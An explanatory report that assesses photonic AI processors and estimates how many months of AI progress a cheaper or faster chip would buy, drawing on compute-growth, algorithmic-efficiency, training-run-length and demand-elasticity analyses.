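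Memory is a problem for every design. In Physics World's *Optical chipmaker focuses on high performance computing*, the head of the optical computing company Lightelligence says that researchers have not solved the "optical memory problem" and expects hybrids of light and electronics to last for at least the next few decades. An optical processor that fetches its weights from ordinary memory would take as long as a GPU with the same memory to read the 200-gigabyte model from the earlier example. It could avoid this delay by keeping all the weights in its optical parts, but the cores that Anderson and colleagues imagine hold 10 million weights each, so a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would need 17,500 of them.

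Attention is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. It compares a matrix of queries with a matrix of keys, both calculated from the text the model is processing. Because this comparison has no fixed weights to leave in place, a mesh would need new settings at every token. Other designs can do the comparison, but they have to convert both matrices. Anderson and colleagues estimated that light's energy advantage on a model like GPT-3 falls from 73-fold with 2,048 tokens of text to 27-fold with 8,192. AI agents often work with far longer texts.

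For the example chip, this would reduce the share of the job that gets cheaper. The earlier estimate of a 2.15-fold gain assumed that the chip's improvement applied to 80 percent of the cost. If a quarter of that 80 percent came from attention that the optical core couldn't speed up, the gain would drop to about 1.7.

### Why the estimates range from a few times to 130,000 times

Zhu and colleagues simulated a mesh, a ring weight bank and a crossbar under the same conditions, with eight 8-by-8 cores, 12 wavelengths, 8-bit numbers and a 5 GHz clock. Their simulator, SimPhony, counts the energy used by the lasers, modulators, detectors, converters and memory. They tested two workloads of 2.1 million multiplications each. One was the part of an attention calculation that compares queries with keys, using 4 queries and 1,024 keys, and the other was an ordinary layer with fixed weights.

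The crossbar was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU. The mesh and the weight bank lost their advantage to converters, data movement and reprogramming, and the mesh could not run the attention job at all. These results deserve some caution because Zhu and others who wrote the review helped design the crossbar, called Lightening-Transformer, and also built the simulator. They used simplified versions of all three designs, and say that newer meshes and weight banks address some of the weaknesses. The comparison is still useful evidence, because the same accounting that favoured their own design also showed how easily an optical chip can lose its energy advantage.

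Demirkiran simulated ADEPT, a design that uses a 128-by-128 mesh for matrix multiplications and electronics for everything else. It avoids the mesh's worst problem by calculating all the settings before the model is deployed. In simulation, ADEPT achieved 5.73 times the throughput per watt of systolic arrays, which are grids of digital multipliers like the one in Google's first TPU. The test models were an image classifier, a speech recogniser and BERT-large, a small language model by today's standards. Demirkiran based the digital arrays on a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations behind current GPUs, so ADEPT's advantage over modern hardware might be smaller. Demirkiran had also worked with Lightmatter, whose chief scientist sat on the thesis committee.

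The largest numbers come from Anderson and colleagues, who asked what a very large optical system could do with very large models.

| Estimate | Energy advantage | Compared with | Optical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, crossbar | More than 1× | B200 | 8-by-8 cores |
| Demirkiran, ADEPT | 5.73× | Systolic arrays | A 128-by-128 core |
| Anderson and colleagues, 530 billion parameters | 140× | A100 | Cores with 10 million weights |
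| Anderson and colleagues, 4 quadrillion parameters | 8,500× | A100 | The same |
| The same model with better electronics | 130,000× | A100 | The same, at 4 bits |

Most of the spread comes from the width of the matrices. A model with 4 quadrillion parameters would be about 23,000 times the size of GPT-3, and each conversion would be shared across hundreds of thousands of multiplications. Its largest layer would need 170,000 optical cores. Anderson and colleagues also assume that the weights stay in place, while Zhu and colleagues include a job in which the weights move along with everything else.

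Anderson and colleagues get from an 8,500-fold advantage to a 130,000-fold one by assuming that the converters use 32 times less energy, partly because they use 4-bit numbers, and that the memory uses five times less. They assume no improvement in the GPU since 2020. They acknowledge that GPUs will improve too and that they are comparing a 4-bit optical system with a 16-bit GPU. They also mention a possible future GPU that needs only 10 femtojoules per multiplication and addition. Compared with that GPU, the 140-fold advantage shrinks to less than fivefold, and the 130,000-fold advantage to about 4,300-fold.

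The figure for a 530-billion-parameter model is the most relevant to a chip that ships in three years, because it doesn't require a model of unprecedented size. It still assumes optical cores far larger than any company has built.

### The processors that exist

Two companies described working optical processors in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter's processor runs language models and game-playing programs at close to the accuracy of ordinary chips. It performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second and uses 78 watts of electricity plus 1.6 watts of light. That is about 1,200 femtojoules per operation, more than the H100 GPU's 700 or so, although the number formats differ slightly and Lightmatter built its chip as a research project. The Lightmatter chip keeps the weights in electronic circuits behind the light detectors, which lets it change them quickly.

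Lightelligence's processor, PACE, contains more than 16,000 optical components and multiplies a 64-by-64 matrix by a vector in as little as 3 nanoseconds. At one such multiplication per nanosecond, it performs about 8 trillion operations a second. A B300 performs about 1,700 times as many, although with lower-precision numbers. PACE's strength is its short delay. Lightelligence demonstrated the processor on Ising problems, which involve finding the lowest-energy arrangement of many interacting magnets. Each step depends on the one before, so the delay per step matters more than the number of operations per second. TechInsights' *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute* reports that the company claimed a 117-fold speed advantage over an Nvidia gaming GPU for an early version of PACE, and that the company chose the Ising problem partly because it needs much less software than AI does.

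The German company Q.ANT has gone further towards selling its processors. According to a company statement in Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre run its hardware in live production, and the first commercial orders came from the cloud provider IONOS in May 2026. In June, Q.ANT showed an image generator and a model for predicting time series running on its second-generation chip. Its often-quoted 30-fold gain in energy efficiency is a target, and it applies only to matrix operations "at the photonic circuit level". This excludes much of the electronics that eliminated the simulated designs' advantage.

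In November 2026 Q.ANT ran a language model on an optical chip paired with an AMD GPU. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* reports that the optical chip replaced an attention layer with a Fourier transform, an operation that light performs naturally. This avoids the problem of multiplying two changing matrices, but it alters the model. A Fourier transform mixes tokens in the same way regardless of their content, while attention mixes them according to their content, so Q.ANT would have to show that the altered model is as good. The announcement gives no figures for quality, speed or energy. Q.ANT plans to sell systems with the new chip in the second half of 2027.

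Iris Nova, a server from the British company Lumai, has run the largest models so far. Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (April 2026) says the server runs 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama model in real time. Light travels through open space inside the machine instead of along waveguides, which leaves room for millions of operations at once. Demirkiran warns that open-space systems need precise alignment and are sensitive to disturbances, so a server that works in an ordinary data centre would be a real advance. Companies and research institutions can already evaluate Iris Nova.

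Lumai says that Iris Nova uses up to 90 percent less energy than conventional systems, but it has published no measurements to support this. Its website also lists a 50-fold gain in performance, but this is part of its roadmap and therefore a target. The company recommends Iris Nova for reading long prompts, where speed is limited by arithmetic, and chips with fast memory for decoding. If reading prompts used half of a service's energy and Iris Nova cut that by 90 percent, the whole service would become about 1.8 times as efficient.

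### The dispute over efficiency

Sceptics argue that doing arithmetic with light would save little energy, because most of a chip's energy goes to other things. Ho and colleagues estimate that arithmetic accounts for only about 150 of the roughly 700 femtojoules that an H100 uses for a 16-bit operation. If optical arithmetic used no energy and nothing else changed, the chip would be just 1.3 times as efficient, and the converters would reduce even that gain. Even *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026), which favours photonics, describes the energy efficiency of optical chips only as "competitive" with that of electronic ones. It argues for photonics on the basis of throughput, because an optical chip can do so many operations at once.

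Supporters reply that light saves energy on moving data as well as on arithmetic. Much of the other 550 femtojoules goes into moving numbers around the chip, but a processor can copy a number carried by a beam of light to thousands of places with almost no extra energy. The advantage also grows with the size of the matrix, and AI models have become much larger. These models also tolerate numbers with fewer bits, which reduces the energy converters use. GPUs benefit from this too, but converters gain more, since going from 8 bits to 4 cuts a converter's energy to a sixteenth.

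The two sides agree on most of the physics but disagree on whether anyone can build optical cores with thousands of rows and columns and supply them with data fast enough, which even Anderson and colleagues call an open challenge. The efficiency of *LightMat-HP* (2026), a combined optical and electronic system, rose from 1.23 billion operations per second per watt on 16-by-16 matrices to 39 billion on 1,024-by-1,024 ones, as the theory predicts. The higher figure only matches an RTX 3060, a gaming GPU from 2021, and some of the power figures come from models. An H100 reaches about 1,400 billion at 16 bits.

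So far, the published measurements support the sceptics. The favourable results come from simulations and from company claims without supporting data. That could change quickly if a customer with an Iris Nova published a fair test.

The example chip's maker advertises operations per dollar, but energy efficiency alone would improve that figure only slightly. Electricity accounts for only about $3,000 of the $33,000 that an H100 costs to buy and run for five years, so a photonic rival with the same price and speed that used 90 percent less energy would lower the total by 8 percent. To be ten times cheaper, it would have to be much cheaper to make. Using less energy matters far more at a site short of electricity, where a tenfold gain in the efficiency of the whole system would allow ten times the compute.

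### Training

None of these demonstrations trained a language model, and training is harder for an optical chip than inference. In inference, the chip can keep the same weights for months and use them billions of times, but in training it has to set them again after every step. *Towards Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing Using Photonics* (2023) notes that ADEPT would have to recalculate its mesh settings after each round of training, which could easily become the bottleneck. Some designs store weights in materials that hold their state without power, but Zhu and colleagues warn that these materials can wear out if the chip rewrites them too often.

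Training also needs more precision, because it adds up a great many tiny adjustments, and precision is what optical chips find most expensive. Demirkiran proposes a way round this that uses remainders. To multiply 9 by 11, the chip can work with their remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7:

| | Divided by 3 | Divided by 5 | Divided by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 9 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Remainder of 11 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
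| Remainder of the product | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The only number from 0 to 104 that leaves the remainders 0, 4 and 1 is 99, so the answer is exact even though the chip's converters never handle a number larger than 6. Light suits this method because a wave's phase, its position in its cycle, starts again after a full turn, just as a remainder starts again at zero.

In simulations, 7-bit arithmetic of this kind was enough to train an image classifier from scratch and to fine-tune two language models, the smaller of which had 125 million parameters. Demirkiran then designed a training chip called Mirage around this arithmetic. With the same energy, the simulated chip trained models 23.8 times as fast on average as systolic arrays did. But Mirage has not been built, and today's leading models are thousands of times larger than those in these tests.

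If the example chip is an optical processor, a forecaster should therefore apply its gain to inference, and mainly to processing prompts. Applying it to training would need separate evidence, such as a training run of a large model on the chip. A gain from an optical interconnect can apply to both training and inference, because the electronic chips it connects can already do both.

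## Converting a hardware gain into months of progress

Suppose the example chip can train large models and its gain on a whole training job is 2.15-fold. Without the chip, AI developers would still have obtained more compute from larger budgets and better ordinary chips, and researchers would have found better algorithms. A forecaster converts the gain into time by working out how long this usual growth would have taken to deliver the same improvement.

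### The formula

If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by *g* multiplied by itself *t* times in *t* years. A one-time gain of *G* is therefore worth

$$t = \frac{\log G}{\log g}$$

years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold gain is worth one year and a hundredfold gain is worth two.

The formula assumes that a capability arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level, that effective compute otherwise grows steadily, and that the hardware gain does not change the growth rate. It gives the eventual lead, which takes time to build up, so a capability due a week after the new chip shipped would arrive hardly any sooner.

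### How fast training compute grows

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months.

Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into three parts, using the models with the most training compute.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
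|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per training run | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

For each row, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the quantity over time. It repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to get the percentiles. The factors multiply, so each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

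The three factors multiply to about 3.6, while training compute in the same analysis grew 4.2-fold a year. The difference comes from missing data, since developers often reveal the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Chips also spent slightly less time idle, but Epoch AI left this out because it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. Including it would have explained about 7 percent of the growth. The split depends somewhat on the choice of models, and the share from more chips rises to 48 percent if the analysis covers the top five instead of the top ten.

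"Faster chips" here means more operations per second from each chip, regardless of price. If the example chip were cheaper than its rivals but no faster, its contribution would appear in the first row, because developers could afford more chips.

### How fast algorithms improve

The usual estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises the study behind this estimate, which covered 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Across these models, the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8- to 6.3-fold. Whitfill and colleagues got a similar figure, about 3.5-fold, from the length of the software tasks that models can complete.

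The price of using models gives a further check. After an adjustment for cheaper hardware, better algorithms lowered the price of achieving a given score on a test of difficult science questions about 3.2-fold a year (90 percent interval 1.5- to 6.8-fold).

Several newer estimates are much higher. Direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, give a central estimate of tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to 400-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys this work and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold.

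Small samples can produce absurd rates of progress. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

Most of these estimates also measure how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and needed only 3 percent of the training compute. But distillation requires a teacher that has already been trained, so it helps much less when a developer is trying to surpass every existing model. For new capabilities, threefold a year is a reasonable starting point, and the higher rates are worth testing as alternatives.

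### What the example chip is worth

With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Suppose a developer keeps its spending fixed and puts half of its chip budget into the example chip. Each dollar spent on the new chip does 2.15 times as much work as a dollar spent on ordinary ones, so the developer gets (1 + 2.15)/2, or about 1.57, times as much compute as it otherwise would. The time gained is

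$$\frac{\log 1.57}{\log 15} \approx 0.17 \text{ years}$$

or about two months. If algorithms stopped improving and effective compute grew only fivefold a year, the same gain would be worth 3.4 months.

| Gain used in the formula | At 15-fold growth | At 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10×, as advertised | 10.2 months | 17.2 months |
| 3.02×, the lead over ordinary chips at launch | 4.9 months | 8.2 months |
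| 2.15×, the gain on a whole job | 3.4 months | 5.7 months |
| 1.57×, with half of purchases | 2.0 months | 3.4 months |

A forecaster who put the advertised figure straight into the formula would get an answer five times too large.

The example chip adds only two months because price-performance is a small part of what drives AI progress. An ordinary year of chip progress, in which operations per dollar grow by 49 percent, is worth 1.8 months at 15-fold growth, and the chip provides slightly more than one such year of progress.

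Epoch AI also tracks capability directly, with an index that combines many tests. The best models' score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models were released in September 2024, so two months of progress equals a little over two points.

The 1.57-fold gain applies only to newly bought compute, but a developer also has older chips. If its purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as the computing power of all AI chips sold, the latest year's purchases make up 60 percent of its total. After a year of buying the example chip, its total compute would be only 1.35 times what it would otherwise have been. That is a lead of 1.3 months, which would approach two months as the older chips became a smaller share of the total. A developer that trained its next model entirely on new chips would get the full gain at once.

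### The same gain in a slower world

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, but the conversion uses a logarithm, so the resulting number of months differs less. The table also shows how that number changes if compute growth slows.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic growth per year | Value of a 1.57-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 50× | 1.0 months |
| 5× | 10× | 1.4 months |
| 5× | 3× | 2.0 months |
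| 2.5× | 3× | 2.7 months |
| 5× | None | 3.4 months |
| None | 3× | 5.0 months |

The chip is equally good in every row. When ordinary progress is slower, the chip's buyers stay ahead of the previous trend for longer, because ordinary progress takes more time to produce the same gain.

Growth in training compute will probably slow. It cannot continue at fivefold a year indefinitely while the supply of new computing power grows only 2.5-fold a year, unless the largest training runs keep taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to build, and that investors facing hundreds of billions of dollars in costs will want returns before they pay for the next step.

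A slowdown in compute growth could delay AI progress by years. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, to forecast when AI will complete software tasks that take a person a month. AI would succeed at half of these tasks in 2029 if the earlier trend continued, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. A chip that arrived during such a slowdown would save much more time than the same chip would today.

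### When better chips also improve the algorithms

The two-month estimate assumes that algorithms would improve threefold a year with or without the new chip. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues described earlier, though, a tenfold jump in compute eventually makes algorithms 10^(λ/β) times as efficient as well. The time gained becomes

$$t = \frac{(1+\lambda/\beta)\,\log G}{(1+\lambda/\beta)\,\log g_C} = \frac{\log G}{\log g_C}$$

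where *g*<sub>C</sub> is the yearly growth in compute alone. The algorithmic terms cancel. A jump in compute brings an extra gain in algorithms, but the ordinary growth in compute was already bringing such gains every year.

With compute growing fivefold, the example chip is then worth 3.4 months, about 2.0 from larger training runs and 1.4 from better algorithms. The gain from algorithms arrives later, since Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithms to take some months to catch up with a change in compute. It also requires the chip to be good at running experiments. If both researchers' time and compute limit progress, the chip is worth between 2.0 and 3.4 months.

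Compute can also determine how much a known algorithm helps. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish advances that help at any scale from those that help mainly with a lot of compute. They tested both kinds on two small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and trained each model for 50,000 steps. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which an algorithm reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. A gain below 1 means the algorithm made training less efficient.

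| Change to the model | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which keeps values inside the network in a steady range | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode the order of tokens | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| These two plus FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention on GPUs | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67× | 0.93× |
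| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some earlier ones | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the changes in the first three rows as independent of compute and those in the last two as dependent on it. As expected, the last two helped more as models grew. But the gain from the supposedly independent changes roughly halved, so they may matter less in large models.

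These results are weak evidence for models thousands of times larger. The two test models differed in size by only about a factor of two, and a full training run of the original model takes around 600,000 steps. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified version in the larger model, which should mean a gain above 1.

Published results from larger models support the distinction better. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer needed 20 to 50 times less compute than its rivals to translate equally well. They also estimate a 7- to 11-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model for each token. Both advances are compute-dependent. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, suggests that such advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative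 gain from algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own experiments. They accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the older LSTM design by 2023. Switching to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and "Chinchilla" scaling, which increases a model's training data as fast as its parameters, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together these changes make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as compute grows.

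So some apparent progress in algorithms may be due to growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how this could mislead researchers. They might see a new algorithm's advantage over an old one grow each year and conclude that people are making more discoveries, when the same discovery is running on larger computers. In that case, a better chip would also produce part of the algorithmic gain, and the value of the example chip would again move towards 3.4 months.

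Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to get these numbers, from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to models trained with about 10²³. Better training data is another possible explanation for fast progress, and Epoch AI thinks it may account for most of that progress. Developers now filter their data heavily and generate some of it with other models. These improvements might not depend on the size of the training run.

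The researcher Tom Davidson objects that developers may not need huge experiments to find the best algorithms, because they can extrapolate from smaller ones. He points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s. If he is right, the chip would help less wealthy research groups test ideas they can't test now, while the leading companies already have enough compute for many of those tests.

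### Why very long training runs may be wasteful

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, but runs may not keep getting longer. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that a very long run will be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Suppose a model takes 12 months to train on ordinary chips, and the example chip will be available in four months. A developer that waits could then train the model in 12/2.15, or 5.6, months and finish more than two months earlier. A three-month run would finish before the new chip was available, so waiting would only delay it.

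With steady progress instead of a single new chip, there is a best length. A developer with a fixed deadline and budget chooses a run of length *L* to maximise

$$L \times e^{-rL}$$

where *r* is the yearly rate at which hardware and algorithms improve, expressed as a natural logarithm. The first term is the time the chips spend working, and the second is the progress the developer gives up by starting early. The product is largest when *L* = 1/*r*. If algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, *r* is 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, and the longest worthwhile run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

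The limit depends heavily on what *r* includes. *The longest training run* originally gave a limit of 3.55 years from better hardware alone, 1.22 years from better hardware and algorithms, and 2.5 months if budgets also grow. Epoch AI later recalculated the limit for hardware and algorithms and got the 8.6 months above (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). It now gives less weight to growing budgets, because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run.

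Developers do not seem to trade the length of a training run against the quality of its hardware. If they did, longer runs would use worse hardware than shorter ones from the same year, but a set of 95 training runs up to 2023 does not show this pattern. The average run in that set used a GPU that had been on the market for about two and a half years. New generations of chips arrive only every year or two, so most developers would gain nothing by starting a few weeks later. Developers can also use their chips for something else after a run ends, which makes buying before the next generation less wasteful.

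One of those runs lasted six months, which contradicts the 2.5-month limit but not the others. A limit of about nine months could still hold even if developers reach it for simpler reasons, such as pressure to release a product. Training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. At that rate they would reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

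If run lengths then stopped growing and nothing else made up for it, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. The example chip's gain would be worth 2.3 months instead of 2.0. Developers could avoid that slowdown by using more chips at once.

### Why a six-week delay may cost only a few days

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI development to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says it is probably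 slightly too low.

Every 17 days of delay loses about one day of progress. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, two and a half days of progress changes it by 2 percent, while the example chip adds 57 percent.

The figures differ so much because the delay is temporary and affects only one use of compute. Anthropic's researchers kept running experiments and improving algorithms during the six weeks, and pretraining can use what they learned when it starts. The example chip, by contrast, would increase the compute available for every later training run.

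A simple model shows how much this matters. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* treats training as a continuous process in which a developer builds up effective compute:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = T \times S$$

*K* is the effective compute used to train the best model so far, *T* is the number of training operations per year, and *S* is the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose *K* normally grows 15-fold a year, but all training stops for six weeks while the developer's chips and algorithms keep improving as usual.

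By the end of the pause, the developer has missed training equal to 37 percent of the *K* it started with. It never makes up that training, but the missing amount soon becomes small compared with the training that follows. A capability due three months after the pause began arrives 23 days late, one due after six months arrives 12 days late, and one due after a year arrives 3 days late. If the example chip instead raised *T* by 57 percent permanently, the extra training would grow along with the total, and the lead would level off near two months.

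This calculation is simpler than the AI Futures Project's model and doesn't reproduce it. But other results from the group's model also suggest that a delay sets progress back further when it slows research. Amodei has proposed that companies wait before using each new AI model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. This wait is a third as long as Anthropic's pretraining delay, but it applies to every new AI model and slows the research that produces the next one.

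A lasting cut to all research compute has a much larger effect. Using a modified version of the model, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* finds that a company with a tenth of the compute for experiments, AI researchers and training would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The comparison holds compute constant after the cut, so nearly all further progress must come from better algorithms, which the company also finds more slowly.

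The time-conversion formula would be misleading in that case, because it assumes that a change in compute doesn't affect the growth rate. If compute stopped growing and research depended on it this strongly, the example chip would shorten the wait for every later capability, so the lead it provides would keep growing as long as those conditions lasted.

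## How spending and supply respond to cheaper compute

The two-month estimate assumed that a developer spends the same amount on chips with or without the example chip. But a developer might spend more because it decides larger training runs are now worth the money, or spend less by training the model it had already planned. Manufacturers may also be unable to make as many chips as developers want.

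### Elasticity and the rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to use, people usually use more of it, and the extra use eats up some of the expected saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity *ε* is the same at every price, a gain of *G* in compute per dollar multiplies purchases and spending by

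$$\text{compute bought} = G^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{spending} = G^{\varepsilon-1}$$

Suppose a developer planned to spend $100 million, and the example chip gives it 1.57 times as much compute per dollar. At an elasticity of 1.5, it spends $125 million and gets about twice the compute it had planned. At 0.5, it spends $80 million and gets about 1.25 times the compute it had planned. The time-conversion formula uses the logarithm of the compute gain, so the months gained are proportional to the elasticity.

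| Elasticity | Compute bought | Change in spending | Months gained at 15-fold growth | Months gained at 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00× | −36% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25× | −20% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.57× | None | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.97× | +25% | 3.0 | 5.1 |

The earlier estimate therefore corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1. At 0.5, the developer saves 20 percent. It would have saved 36 percent if it had done only the work it had planned, so the rebound offsets 44 percent of the possible saving. At 1.5, the rebound exceeds the possible saving and total spending rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

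Both elasticities are illustrative, not measured. The estimates in months also assume that the extra compute goes into developing models. A developer that uses it to serve more customers will not reach a new capability any sooner, unless the revenue from those customers funds more development.

### Will AI companies spend more or less?

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention with V3, a model that matched the best open models with about a tenth of their training compute. Many commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer GPUs. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI agreed that spending would probably rise but thought the paradox was a poor argument for it, because greater efficiency does not necessarily increase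 consumption. More efficient use of water has often raised total use, but better fuel economy in vehicles has mostly just made driving cheaper, and most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total consumption.

Epoch AI's own argument starts from whether AI is a substitute for other things people buy or a complement to them. In a standard economic model, the ratio of spending on AI to spending on everything else follows

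$$\frac{S_{\text{AI}}}{S_{\text{other}}} \propto \left(\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{other}}}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

where *S* is spending, *p* is price and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If the price of AI halves and *σ* is 2, the ratio doubles. If *σ* is 0.5, the ratio falls by 29 percent. While AI takes only a small share of all spending, *σ* is almost the same number as *ε* in the earlier formula.

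A high *σ* is plausible if AI can do work that companies now pay people to do, because each fall in the price of AI gives companies a reason to move money from wages to AI. The amount they could move is large, since wages and other pay make up about 60 percent of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6 percent. If AI were only useful as an assistant, and each employee needed just one, a lower price would mainly reduce what companies spend on AI.

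Epoch AI says that greater efficiency can make large training runs more attractive because the same budget produces a better model. It expects this effect from DeepSeek's design changes, which should also help at larger scales, but expects much less of it from distillation. Similarly, developers have much more reason to raise their budgets for a chip that can train the largest models than for one that only runs small models cheaply.

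The historical evidence for this argument is weaker than it looks. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were becoming more efficient. Epoch AI says this directly contradicts the idea that efficiency lowers spending, but spending might have risen just as much, or more, without the efficiency gains. The effect of hardware prices is also hard to isolate. Price-performance has grown by 49 percent a year, and the computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If lower prices had caused all of that growth in computing power, the elasticity of demand would be log 2.5 / log 1.49, or about 2.3. The true elasticity is probably lower, because models also became far more useful and demand would have grown even at constant prices.

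Cheaper computing has not always raised the share of GDP spent on computers. The inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, but the share then fell even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, since few people need a second phone. It accepts that spending on AI could also fall as a share of GDP unless AI replaces labour on a large scale.

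Fuel economy is a useful counterexample because fuel is only part of the cost of driving, and drivers have limited time. Compute is also only part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI estimates that it makes up 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown. If compute became 36 percent cheaper, such a company's total costs would fall by only about a fifth, and its customers would respond to that smaller drop.

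For the next few years, an elasticity above 1 still seems more likely than one below it, because the market does not look saturated. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026.

### When sellers cannot make enough chips

All of this assumes that buyers can get as many chips as they want at the new price. If they can't, the seller can raise the price and keep part of the gain as profit. Suppose an ordinary chip costs $30,000 and the example chip does the same work for $14,000. If its maker can produce only a tenth of what buyers want at that price, the maker can charge $28,000 and still sell every chip. A developer that spends half its budget on the example chip then gets only 4% more compute than before, which is worth about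 five days instead of two months.

The wider effect depends on what the chip needs. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins them, and the finished chip needs electricity. The compute that the world can add in a year is

$$C = \min_i \left(R_i \times c_i\right)$$

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the supply of input *i* and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the compute that one unit of that input supports. Suppose there are enough logic dies for 12 units of compute, enough packaging for 10, enough electricity for 9 and enough memory for 8. The total is 8. A design that gets twice as much compute from each logic die leaves it at 8, however cheap the design is. A design that needs half as much memory raises the total to 9, at which point electricity becomes the limit.

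When memory is scarce, a cheaper chip that needs the same kind of memory as rival chips mostly diverts supply from them. Its maker may make large profits without adding much to the world's compute.

Nvidia's profits show that it has had the stronger position. It reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so its products cost about $25 to make for every $100 of sales. The margin is high partly because chips are scarce, and partly because Nvidia has good software and few strong rivals. If competition forced it to accept a 50 percent margin, it could halve its prices, which would shrink the example chip's threefold lead to 1.5-fold. But Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while it can sell everything it makes.

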